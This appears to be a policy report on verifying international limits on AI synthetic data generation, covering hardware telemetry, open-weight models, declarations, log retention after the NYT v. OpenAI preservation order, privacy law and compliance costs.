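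The monitor also caught a training method that communicates less, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that future methods might stay under the limit. They acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify the monitor's reports, because it is ordinary software on the operator's own machines. They also say they haven't established whether the limit would prevent reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and then trains briefly on the scores.

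The tutoring company's job would fit under this limit, because a single connection sending 1 megabyte a second could transfer all 160 gigabytes of text in less than two days.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software recognised training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which were new to the software. The method also relies on hardware that prevents operators from altering the readings, which would still have to be developed.

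A verifier can avoid relying on the chip's readings by attaching its own sensor to the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), recording the power use of one H200 chip as it ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, because power use briefly dropped.

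These methods learn from examples of training, which an operator might try to disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead gave the software recordings of permitted work only and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method can fail, sometimes without warning, if the reference recordings are incomplete or somebody has tampered with them. The test used a single chip. If every chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

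### Why generation looks like ordinary service

None of these tests was meant to distinguish a job that generates a dataset from a service that answers users. Both are inference, and the chips do the same work whether a user reads the output once or a company keeps it to train a model. The difference arises later, when somebody stores the text, often on a computer that the verifier isn't monitoring.

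Kimpson's recordings may offer a partial clue. When the software had references only for writing tokens, it flagged every recording of a chip reading prompts, so the two activities look different from outside. A verifier might therefore be able to estimate how much time a site's chips spent on each. The tutoring company's example log entry has 310 tokens read and 5,100 written. By contrast, Cankaya cites an average of about 5,400 tokens read and 600 written in late 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

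A site that generated far more tokens than it processed as input would be worth asking about, but the ratio alone wouldn't show that its declaration was false or incomplete. A short request for a difficult proof can also produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. Checking the ratio would also miss Nvidia's rewriting of web pages, because the model processed more input than it generated.

Baker and colleagues say that workload classification is too coarse to complete any of their four checks. It would still help verify an agreement that limits training, by showing that a site only ran finished models. But a verifier looking for undeclared generation would learn only that the chips were running models, which the agreement permits.

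### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others into six layers, each of which could carry out all four checks on its own if it worked fully. They don't estimate when each layer will be ready, but they describe the obstacles.

| Layer | What it could contribute for a generation job | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed certificates of which model produced which output | Limited versions exist, but severe security problems remain, and some chips may need replacing |
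| Network taps | Records of data passing between machines | Needs more engineering; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside chips | Estimates of total work, with trusted computers to rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems; needs new equipment and secure sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about false or missing declarations | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
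| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation | Has precedents, and one state may be able to act alone; effectiveness unclear |

They expect operators to be able to get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. Ansari's survey of tools for monitoring inference, however, rates simple records of which region or data centre served a request as deployable, and three of the four providers surveyed offered them. Ansari gives proof that inference ran inside secure hardware the lower rating "near-term", and rates monitoring the power used by each request as "speculative", with no product on sale.

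A whistleblower programme could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, so that an engineer could notice a job missing from the list. Employees would also meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to keep them quiet. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Interviews would use a narrow set of agreed questions to protect other company secrets.

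Both methods work best when a violation involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but generating a dataset with an existing model might need only a few engineers. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would be reliable for small-scale uses of AI, and they expect such uses to fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think network taps and security features inside chips might still work at that scale, but neither is ready to resist a determined operator.

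Inspections are only a supplement in this scheme. Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment, but they can't tell by looking at a chip what it generated last month. They are also likely to miss a well-hidden data centre, even with satellite images. Baker and colleagues would rather track chips from the factory to their destruction and check the locations and owners of a random sample. They suggest that owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt, although 92 H100s could generate the tutoring company's dataset in five days.

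## Open-weight models and generation without a provider

If the tutoring company owned the 92 H100s needed to generate its dataset in five days, it could download an open-weight teacher and run it on them. Declarations, customer checks and logs all depend on a provider, so none of them would apply to this job.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the parameters, or weights, of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The company's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives two commands for running it, one to install free software and one to start the model at an address on the operator's own computer. The operator needs no account, so nobody checks who owns the operator's company, and no bill records the tokens used. There are also no terms of service like those many closed providers use to stop customers from training competing models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes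 how the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on classified computers cut off from outside networks, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate.

The operator can also switch off the watermark. Recomputation becomes easier in one respect, because a verifier can download the same weights and rerun a logged request without asking a company to expose a secret model. This works only if the operator kept a log.

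### The strongest models and how far they trail

Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives it 55 points on an index of ten tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and three other closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, at 53. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a score of 46 to 47 for Kimi, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Kimi's scores may differ because of the reasoning setting, since Moonshot offers three.

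| Open-weight model | Developer | Gap to closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 3 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index | October 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 6 to 7 months in cyber tests | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 8 months overall | Tested in April 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 9 points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index | Both models released in August 2025 |

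The GLM-5.3 figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The DeepSeek figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Alibaba announced in July that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

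Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January across many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth because developers can train models to do well on questions they have seen.

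The lag in months between open-weight and closed models matters less under an agreement that stops large training runs. The closed models would stop improving too, so open-weight models published before the agreement would not fall further behind.

### What the licences allow

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Its conditions cover copies and modified versions of the model, and they do not restrict training another model on text the model generates. DeepSeek went further by expressly permitting distillation when it released R1 in January 2025.

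Other developers have set conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to begin its name with "Llama". Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. For the earlier Kimi K3, Xinhua reports that developers may download, run and adapt the model for internal research or end-user products. Training the tutoring company's own student model seems to fit that description, but selling the dataset to another developer might not.

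Licences do little to help a verifier. The model's developer has to enforce the licence, usually after discovering a breach, and nothing obliges the user to record how much text the model wrote. Meta's naming rule comes closest to a provenance duty, because the student model's name would disclose its teacher. The rule doesn't affect a student that its developer never distributes.

### Weights that nobody can recall

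The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues accepts that people will keep using published weights, because preventing it isn't feasible. To prevent large modifications, it caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that cap allows further training on about 160 billion tokens, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 16 billion.

Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

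### How good a teacher has to be

Evidence suggests that models other than the best closed ones can produce useful training data by rewriting web pages, so the reporting gap for open-weight models matters.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* at the data company DatologyAI, where they developed a rewriting method called BeyondWeb. In one experiment, four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each produced 10 billion tokens of rewritten web text using the same prompt. They then trained a student model with 1 billion parameters on each set, mixed with 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

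Student models trained on web text alone averaged 45.5% across 14 tests. Those trained on mixtures that included rewritten text scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, whichever model had done the rewriting. OLMo-2-7B produced the best data, although it had the lowest test scores of the rewriters. Larger rewriters produced better data, but the gains shrank with size. Students averaged 47.3% with a rewriter of 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion.

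The rewriting method made more difference. The same kind of student reached 50.4% with BeyondWeb. In a larger test, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on BeyondWeb scored 60.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter student trained on Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset, scored 58.6%. Training these two students took about 3 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. Both are below the draft agreement's monitoring threshold, and better data made up for almost three times as much computing. DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it gains if the rewriting method matters more than the rewriting model, but Nvidia's Nemotron-CC team also found a small rewriter good enough.

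Rewriting a web page is an easy case because the page already contains the knowledge. Maini and colleagues expect larger models to have an advantage in generating reasoning data, where the skill has to come from the teacher model. But the highest-scoring model isn't always the best teacher. OpenThoughts, a 2025 project that built open reasoning datasets, trained better student models on output from Alibaba's open QwQ-32B than on output from DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher on some reasoning tests.

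Training data for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, probably depends more on the teacher model, because a teacher that never finishes a task produces no successful attempts to learn from. Open models' results vary by field. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces Moonshot's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, where K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On the science version, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1.

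A developer can partly make up for a weaker teacher by generating more attempts and keeping the successes. If every attempt at a science task succeeded at those rates, K3.1 Pro would need 2.6 attempts for each success and Astra 1.5, so switching to the open model would take about 1.8 times as many attempts. The averages hide tasks that the weaker model can't solve at all, and more attempts don't help with those. Security work is one field where open models can already succeed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

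Companies already train on open models' outputs:

- DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples made with R1.
- The model that rewrote web pages for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC was Mistral NeMo, which is open.
- DatologyAI used BeyondWeb in preparing the 7 trillion tokens on which Arcee AI trained AFM-4.5B.

### Making chip operators report

Whoever runs an open-weight model still needs chips, so an agreement could require the chips' operator to file the declaration. The operator would give the volume, the dates and a fingerprint of the model file, which the verifier could compare with the published model's fingerprint. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so an operator that had modified the model would have to name the original and show the verifier the modified file. If a company rents bare machines from another, the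 owner knows the rental hours and the renter knows how many tokens were generated, so both should sign the declaration.

How many chips would such a rule have to find? Suppose an operator wants 500 billion tokens, as many as in GLM-4.5's reasoning data, within 60 days. With Kimi K3.1 Pro as the teacher, the job takes:

2 × (104 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) ≈ 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP

Sixty days are 5.2 million seconds, so the chips must perform a combined 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, approximately. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Chips usually run well below their peak when they generate text, because they fetch parameters from memory for every token. The table gives the number of H100s needed at three levels of efficiency, with the smaller open model GLM-4.5 for comparison.

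| Share of peak speed | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 104 billion active parameters | GLM-4.5, 32 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 for speed, but 35 for memory | 7 |
| 20% | 51 | 16 |
| 5% | 203 | 63 |

The speed customers get suggests a chip count near the bottom of the table. Artificial Analysis measured 77 tokens per second for K3.1 Pro, so the job would need about 1,250 requests running at once. If a group of 64 H100s could serve 250 requests at once, the operator would need 320 chips. Buying the text from Moonshot at $10 per million tokens would cost $5 million. Buying 203 H100s at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues would cost about $6.3 million, and the operator would still own the chips afterwards.

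The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored groups also limits their memory to 1.28 terabytes, which incidentally helps the verifier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so an operator could run it quickly only in a group that the draft already covers. GLM-4.5 needs about 0.36 terabytes and fits easily into an unmonitored group. At 5% of peak speed, four separate groups of 16 H100s running it could write the 500 billion tokens in the 60 days. The groups would not need a network between them, because the operator could merge the files afterwards.

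A group of 50 to 300 chips is also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Their draft instead relies on each state keeping a register of its chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Smaller groups might have to move into larger monitored data centres, where owners would use them remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly forecasts that most existing chips will enter monitoring through declarations when an agreement begins, which leaves the verifier to search for those that owners conceal.

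*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a more intrusive measure, in which software would scan all prompts and outputs for forbidden research. Because running a model takes few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant group. Declarations of output volume have the same weakness but don't require anyone to read the text.

### Hosts, future releases and frontier teachers

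Many users of open models buy text from a host, a company that runs the model for them. According to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand for Kimi K3 forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers within three days, and publishing the weights let other companies serve the model too. Hosts have accounts and meter usage as other providers do, so a duty on whoever sells a model's output would cover them without special rules. Hosts have to add up tokens by customer, though, because a single job of 500 billion tokens would not stand out in their totals. People's Daily reports that customers used 119 trillion tokens from Chinese models through the service OpenRouter in one November week, and such a job would be less than half a percent of that. A customer that wanted to avoid the count would rent chips and run the model itself.

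An agreement could set conditions on future models before their release. It could require developers to include a reporting clause in the licence, or to train the watermark into the weights so that the operator can't simply switch it off. Only honest users would comply with the clause. Training in a watermark is technically possible, but in earlier experiments the mark faded when the model was trained further on ordinary text. The strictest condition would keep the most capable weights private. Governments on both sides have reasons to resist this. Chinese state media present open models as a national achievement, and OpenAI promoted its own open release as a way to spread "democratic AI rails". A company that had to declare every large job might also prefer to publish its weights, unless publishing them created obligations too.

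The easiest option is to accept the gap and ask for declarations only from providers of the strongest closed teachers. This was a reasonable tradeoff until autumn 2026, because a developer who avoided reporting had to use a teacher several months older. K3.1 Pro makes it less reasonable. If one index ranks this open model above GPT-6 Astra, a rule that covers Astra but not K3.1 Pro mostly burdens Astra's customers. For web rewriting, however, accepting the gap has almost no downside.

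The most useful approach is probably to require reports from everyone who sells a model's output, whether the model is open or closed, and from operators of monitored chip groups who generate output for their own use. Own-use jobs on fewer than 16 H100s would still go unreported. Lowering the monitoring limit to eight, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possibility, would halve the amount each unmonitored group could generate.

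### Objections from open-source developers and researchers

Open-source advocates suspect that closed companies want rules for commercial reasons. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. This is a strong argument against limits on releases, because closed companies would gain directly from them, but a weaker one against a duty on chip operators, which would treat open and closed models alike.

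Researchers could object to the paperwork. Maini and colleagues compared six rewriting models and generated 10 billion tokens with each, so a threshold of 5 billion tokens for every model would have required six declarations for harmless experiments. Most such declarations would also be impossible to check, because one H100 running at half its peak speed could generate the 10 billion tokens from the largest rewriter, a 14-billion-parameter model, in a little over three days. Setting the threshold by the strength of the teacher model, with 500 billion tokens for weaker models, would exempt all six.

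Privacy is a harder objection to answer. People often run open models on their own servers because they can't send their data elsewhere, and People's Daily describes this as crucial for users with strict privacy requirements. A hospital that generated synthetic patient records to train its own model would have to tell an authority how much it had generated and why. The form doesn't include the generated text, but a small organisation's purpose and volume may still reveal a good deal.

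Governments may be the least willing to report. Part of the appeal of gpt-oss for classified work is that no outside company knows how an agency uses it. A declaration to an international body would remove that secrecy, but exempting classified computers would let a state generate anything on them without reporting it.

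## Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The objections to reporting concern three kinds of information. Users, such as a hospital or someone asking a chatbot about an illness, want to keep what they wrote private. AI companies want to hide how they build their models and how much business they do. The table shows what each proposed record would expose.

| Record | What users wrote | How companies build models | How much business they do | Who sees it |
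|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nothing | The teacher, the customer's purpose and the student's size | One large sale | National authority and verifier |
| Customer identification | Nothing | Nothing | The names of large customers | Provider, then the authority |
| Log entries | Fingerprints only, unless the provider must also keep the text | Model version, chips and software | Every request | Provider; the verifier for sampled entries |
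| Daily commitment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Verifier |
| Provenance record | Nothing | The teacher and any parent datasets | The size of the order | Anyone who obtains the dataset |
| Rerun of a sample | A few hundred prompts and answers | The teacher's parameters | Nothing | A machine in a sealed room |
| Chip-hour records | Nothing | The time spent on training | The site's total activity | Verifier |

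The provenance record has the widest audience because it accompanies the data. If the tutoring company sold its 10 billion tokens, the buyer could see from the manifests that the company had discarded three quarters of the teacher model's output, and might work out how strict its filter was.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A New York court has already required OpenAI to keep model outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and they argued that people who used it to get articles were especially likely to delete their chats.

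In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

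According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements. The tutoring company's prompts and answers would therefore have fallen under the order unless the company had a zero-retention agreement.

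OpenAI's duty under the preservation order lasted 136 days, until 26 September 2025. Both sides agreed to the terms for ending it in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

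In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) argued that people tell ChatGPT about their finances and illnesses, and that businesses trust its models with trade secrets. It said compliance would take months of engineering, and that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the billions of chats it already kept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported OpenAI, pointing out that 19 American states and the European Union protect a right to delete personal data, and that hackers can steal stored data and police can demand it.

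Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questioned OpenAI's stance on privacy, saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place.

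OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the data it had set aside "at this time". The publishers obtained other chats that the company had kept in the ordinary course of business. They had asked for 120 million and accepted a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

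National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied the judges: a sample that was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. It adds that when one side runs the search, the other may not be able to tell whether the results are complete. A verifier who let a provider search its own logs for undeclared jobs would have the same problem.

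In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows copyright cases. Data that a company keeps for one purpose can therefore be used for another.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order is still in dispute. The publishers, filing as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court for sanctions in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order and has destroyed nearly all its API logs since the Times sued. They also say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled chats because the originals were gone. If they are right, a federal judge's order did not stop the deletions. Daily commitments would not have prevented this either, but they would have let the publishers prove which entries were missing.

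### Zero retention and European law

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. A duty to keep the text of declared jobs for a year would break the promise of zero retention, which large customers have shown they value highly.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention minimum for its strongest models in June 2026. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some companies, including Microsoft, restricted internal use of the models. After talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced in September that it would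 let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention.

An agreement that bound every provider would remove providers' fear of losing customers to a laxer rival, but it would not help a bank or hospital whose legal duties prevent it from leaving data with a provider. For these customers, storage under their own control is better, as long as a missing record counts as a failed check.

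Zero retention already has a narrow legal exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for zero-retention customers, because American law requires it to report them. Zero retention may also not cover metadata (information about requests, such as their time and size) and other operational data, so Willing advises buyers to ask whether it does. A provider that bills by the token must keep token counts, so declaring them would not breach a promise to delete prompts and answers.

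The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, and it gives people the right to ask for their data to be erased. The right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. A European provider would therefore need the reporting duty written into EU or national law. The GDPR also recognises a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, and an AI treaty could serve as that agreement.

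A log that leaves out the text could still raise legal questions. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the messages, for between six months and two years. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, whether or not they had any connection with serious crime. A rule for jobs above 5 billion tokens would affect far fewer people, and worked algebra contains no personal data. But the tutoring company's log would still identify the employee who ran the job, and a hospital's synthetic records could count as personal data if they revealed something about real patients.

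A provider can erase an entry from a hash tree by deleting its contents and the random number added before hashing, and keeping only the entry's hash. The remaining entries can still be checked against the same top hash, and nobody can test guesses about the deleted contents against the hash that was kept. The verifier would need a list of lawful erasures, because otherwise a dishonest provider could delete any entry it wanted to hide and claim that a customer had requested it.

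### What totals give away

Lawyers treat such figures as confidential even in court filings. The public copy of the publishers' motion omits the share of chats that OpenAI deleted, and that of OpenAI's objection omits the cost of keeping them.

Suppose an AI company usually generates 100 billion tokens a month for its own use, then generates 1.5 trillion in March. A competitor who saw these figures would reasonably guess that the company was preparing data for a new model. If the declaration also named the teacher model and gave the purpose as "worked solutions in chemistry", the competitor would learn where the new model was likely to improve.

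Two totals together can reveal more than either alone. The tutoring company's job took 4 × 10^22 FLOP and produced 40 billion tokens, which is 10^12 FLOP per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the teacher must use about 500 billion parameters for each token, a figure that providers of closed models rarely publish. Token counts and chip-hours can also reveal a profit margin. The customer paid $200,000 for the job, and its 11,000 chip-hours cost about $22,000 if an H100 costs $2 an hour.

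Comparing tokens with chip-hours is the simplest way for a verifier to detect a false declaration, but it also reveals an honest company's model size and costs to the verifier or anyone else who makes the comparison.

### Ranges, delays and fingerprints

Reporting in ranges would make the calculation less precise. If the form placed the tutoring company's job between 5 and 50 billion tokens, someone who knew the FLOP count could conclude only that the teacher had between 400 billion and 4 trillion active parameters. Ranges would also hide modest changes in output, though the jump from 100 billion to 1.5 trillion would still show.

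Reporting ranges instead of exact figures also makes verification harder. Ten jobs in the lowest range could total anything from 50 to 500 billion tokens, so the verifier could not tell whether a customer had split up a large job. The provider could sensibly give the exact figures to its own national authority and only ranges to other states. It would commit to the exact figures at the same time, so that an inspector could later demand them.

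Delaying reports would protect news about coming products. Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as models needing extra safeguards on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November 2026, 83 and 70 days apart. At that pace, a competitor who received totals three months late would usually learn about a job after its product had appeared. But three months is long enough to train the tutoring company's student model more than 60 times. A delay is therefore acceptable for publication or for general reports to other governments, but not for the first report to the authority that has to act on it.

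Fingerprints suit this arrangement because the provider can hand over a commitment on the day a job ends and disclose the figures later, but a verifier can learn nothing from them until somebody supplies the original. A zero-retention provider could hash each answer before deleting it, but the customer would then have to produce the text for any check.

Another way to protect text is to let software read it and report only a result, as in OpenAI's planned system for zero-retention customers. A similar system for generation jobs could report whether the stored answers match the declared volume and subject. The verifier would have to examine the software and confirm that it received all the data. Otherwise, the verifier would be relying on the inspected party's own search results.

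### Sealed machines and zero-knowledge proofs

Sealed hardware would let the verifier use exact figures without seeing them. A machine that both sides had inspected could take in the token count, chip-hours and model size, check them against each other, and report only "consistent" or "inconsistent". The same machine could rerun a sample of answers on the actual teacher model.

The permitted output would leak almost nothing. Three hundred yes-or-no results contain at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, while a teacher with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. The provider's greater risk is loading those parameters into a machine that a rival government helped to inspect. Baker and colleagues found severe security problems in the protective features of existing chips, so much of the protection would have to come from the room around the machine, through guards,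 shielding and control over every cable. The machine would also need to erase the customers' sampled prompts afterwards.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could, in principle, use one to prove that a model with a given fingerprint generated a given answer, without giving the verifier access to the model.

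This takes too much computation to use on whole datasets. At the speed reported in *Seal, Then Sample*, proving all 8 million of the tutoring company's answers one after another would take almost 13,000 years.

Proofs about the log take much less computation because they involve only hashing and addition. The provider could prove that one customer's token counts under its committed top hash add up to less than 50 billion, without disclosing the total. Proving a standard SHA-256 hash takes roughly 25,000 elementary steps for each 64-byte block of data. The tutoring company's log would need around 1.5 trillion steps, including the hash tree. A server that handled a million steps a second would finish in about two and a half weeks, and hash functions designed for such proofs would shorten this considerably. But a proof that the logged numbers add up would not show that the provider logged the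 right ones.

### A register that thieves would want

The register of dataset copies would help thieves as well as inspectors find datasets, because it would record who holds each one, what it teaches, which model wrote it and which server it is on. A dataset of 500 billion reasoning tokens could cost $5 million to generate with Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's prices, but it takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer who stole it would get the data without paying for the computing or filing a declaration.

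A central register would make every declared dataset vulnerable to a single break-in. National authorities could instead keep the storage addresses in separate systems and give the verifier only job numbers and commitments. Inspectors would receive an address once they had chosen a site to visit. This would reduce the damage from one theft, but a national authority would know about each inspection beforehand.

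Courts could also give outsiders access to the register. A publisher might want to search generation logs for its articles, and an AI company might want a rival's logs to prove that the rival had distilled a protected model. The New York case suggests that a judge would weigh privacy against relevance and might well order disclosure. An agreement would need a rule, backed by national law, that declarations and logs can be used only for verification. Otherwise, companies would have good reason to record as little as possible.

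### What compliance would cost

For a single job, people's time would cost far more than computing. The table gives the estimated cost of checking the tutoring company's job, based on an assumed rate of $100 an hour for staff time and the storage prices given by Baker and colleagues. The staff hours are guesses.

| Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Filling in and matching both declarations, 15 hours | $1,500 |
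| Checking who owns the customer, 5 hours | $500 |
| Keeping the log and text for a year | About $7 |
| Rerunning 300 answers | About $1 of chip time, plus 10 hours of staff time at $1,000 |
| Total | About $3,000 |

This is 1.5% of the $200,000 that the company paid for its text. If providers declared 1,000 such jobs a year, the total would be about $3 million, not including the cost of building the system and the sealed rooms.

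A fixed cost per job is proportionally highest for small jobs. Generating the text for even the largest model in the DatologyAI team's rewriting experiments would cost about $150, at $2 an hour for an H100, and a full check would cost 20 times as much. This is another reason to set high thresholds for weak teachers and to check only a random selection of declared jobs.

Physical monitoring is much more expensive. At the chip prices in Scher and colleagues' draft, the chips for a site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. Cankaya's upper limit for network taps and their protection is a tenth of the hardware's price, which would be $31 million for that site.

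Getting access to text also takes time and labor, as the New York case shows. OpenAI estimated that removing personal details from 20 million chats would take one engineer three to four weeks, working a fifth of normal hours. Its first version, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. By the publishers' count, the dispute over OpenAI's data involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. A verifier without a court's powers would probably have at least as much difficulty with an uncooperative company.

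### Token counts without the text

The cheapest scheme would collect token counts and customer names but not the text. Providers already have the counts, disclosing them would break no zero-retention promise, and the paperwork for a large job would cost about 1% of its price. The verifier would also learn who is buying unusual amounts of text from the strongest models, which it doesn't know now. Because so little is known about the scale of this trade, a list of those buyers could be worth having even if some entries were wrong.

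Reported output counts are weak proof of what a customer is doing, because a company with something to hide may report a false number, and even a true number reveals little about intent. This problem gets worse as the stakes rise, because the customers a verifier worries about most have the best reasons to lie. Counts are more useful for deciding where to look, which is how tax authorities use most of the returns they receive.

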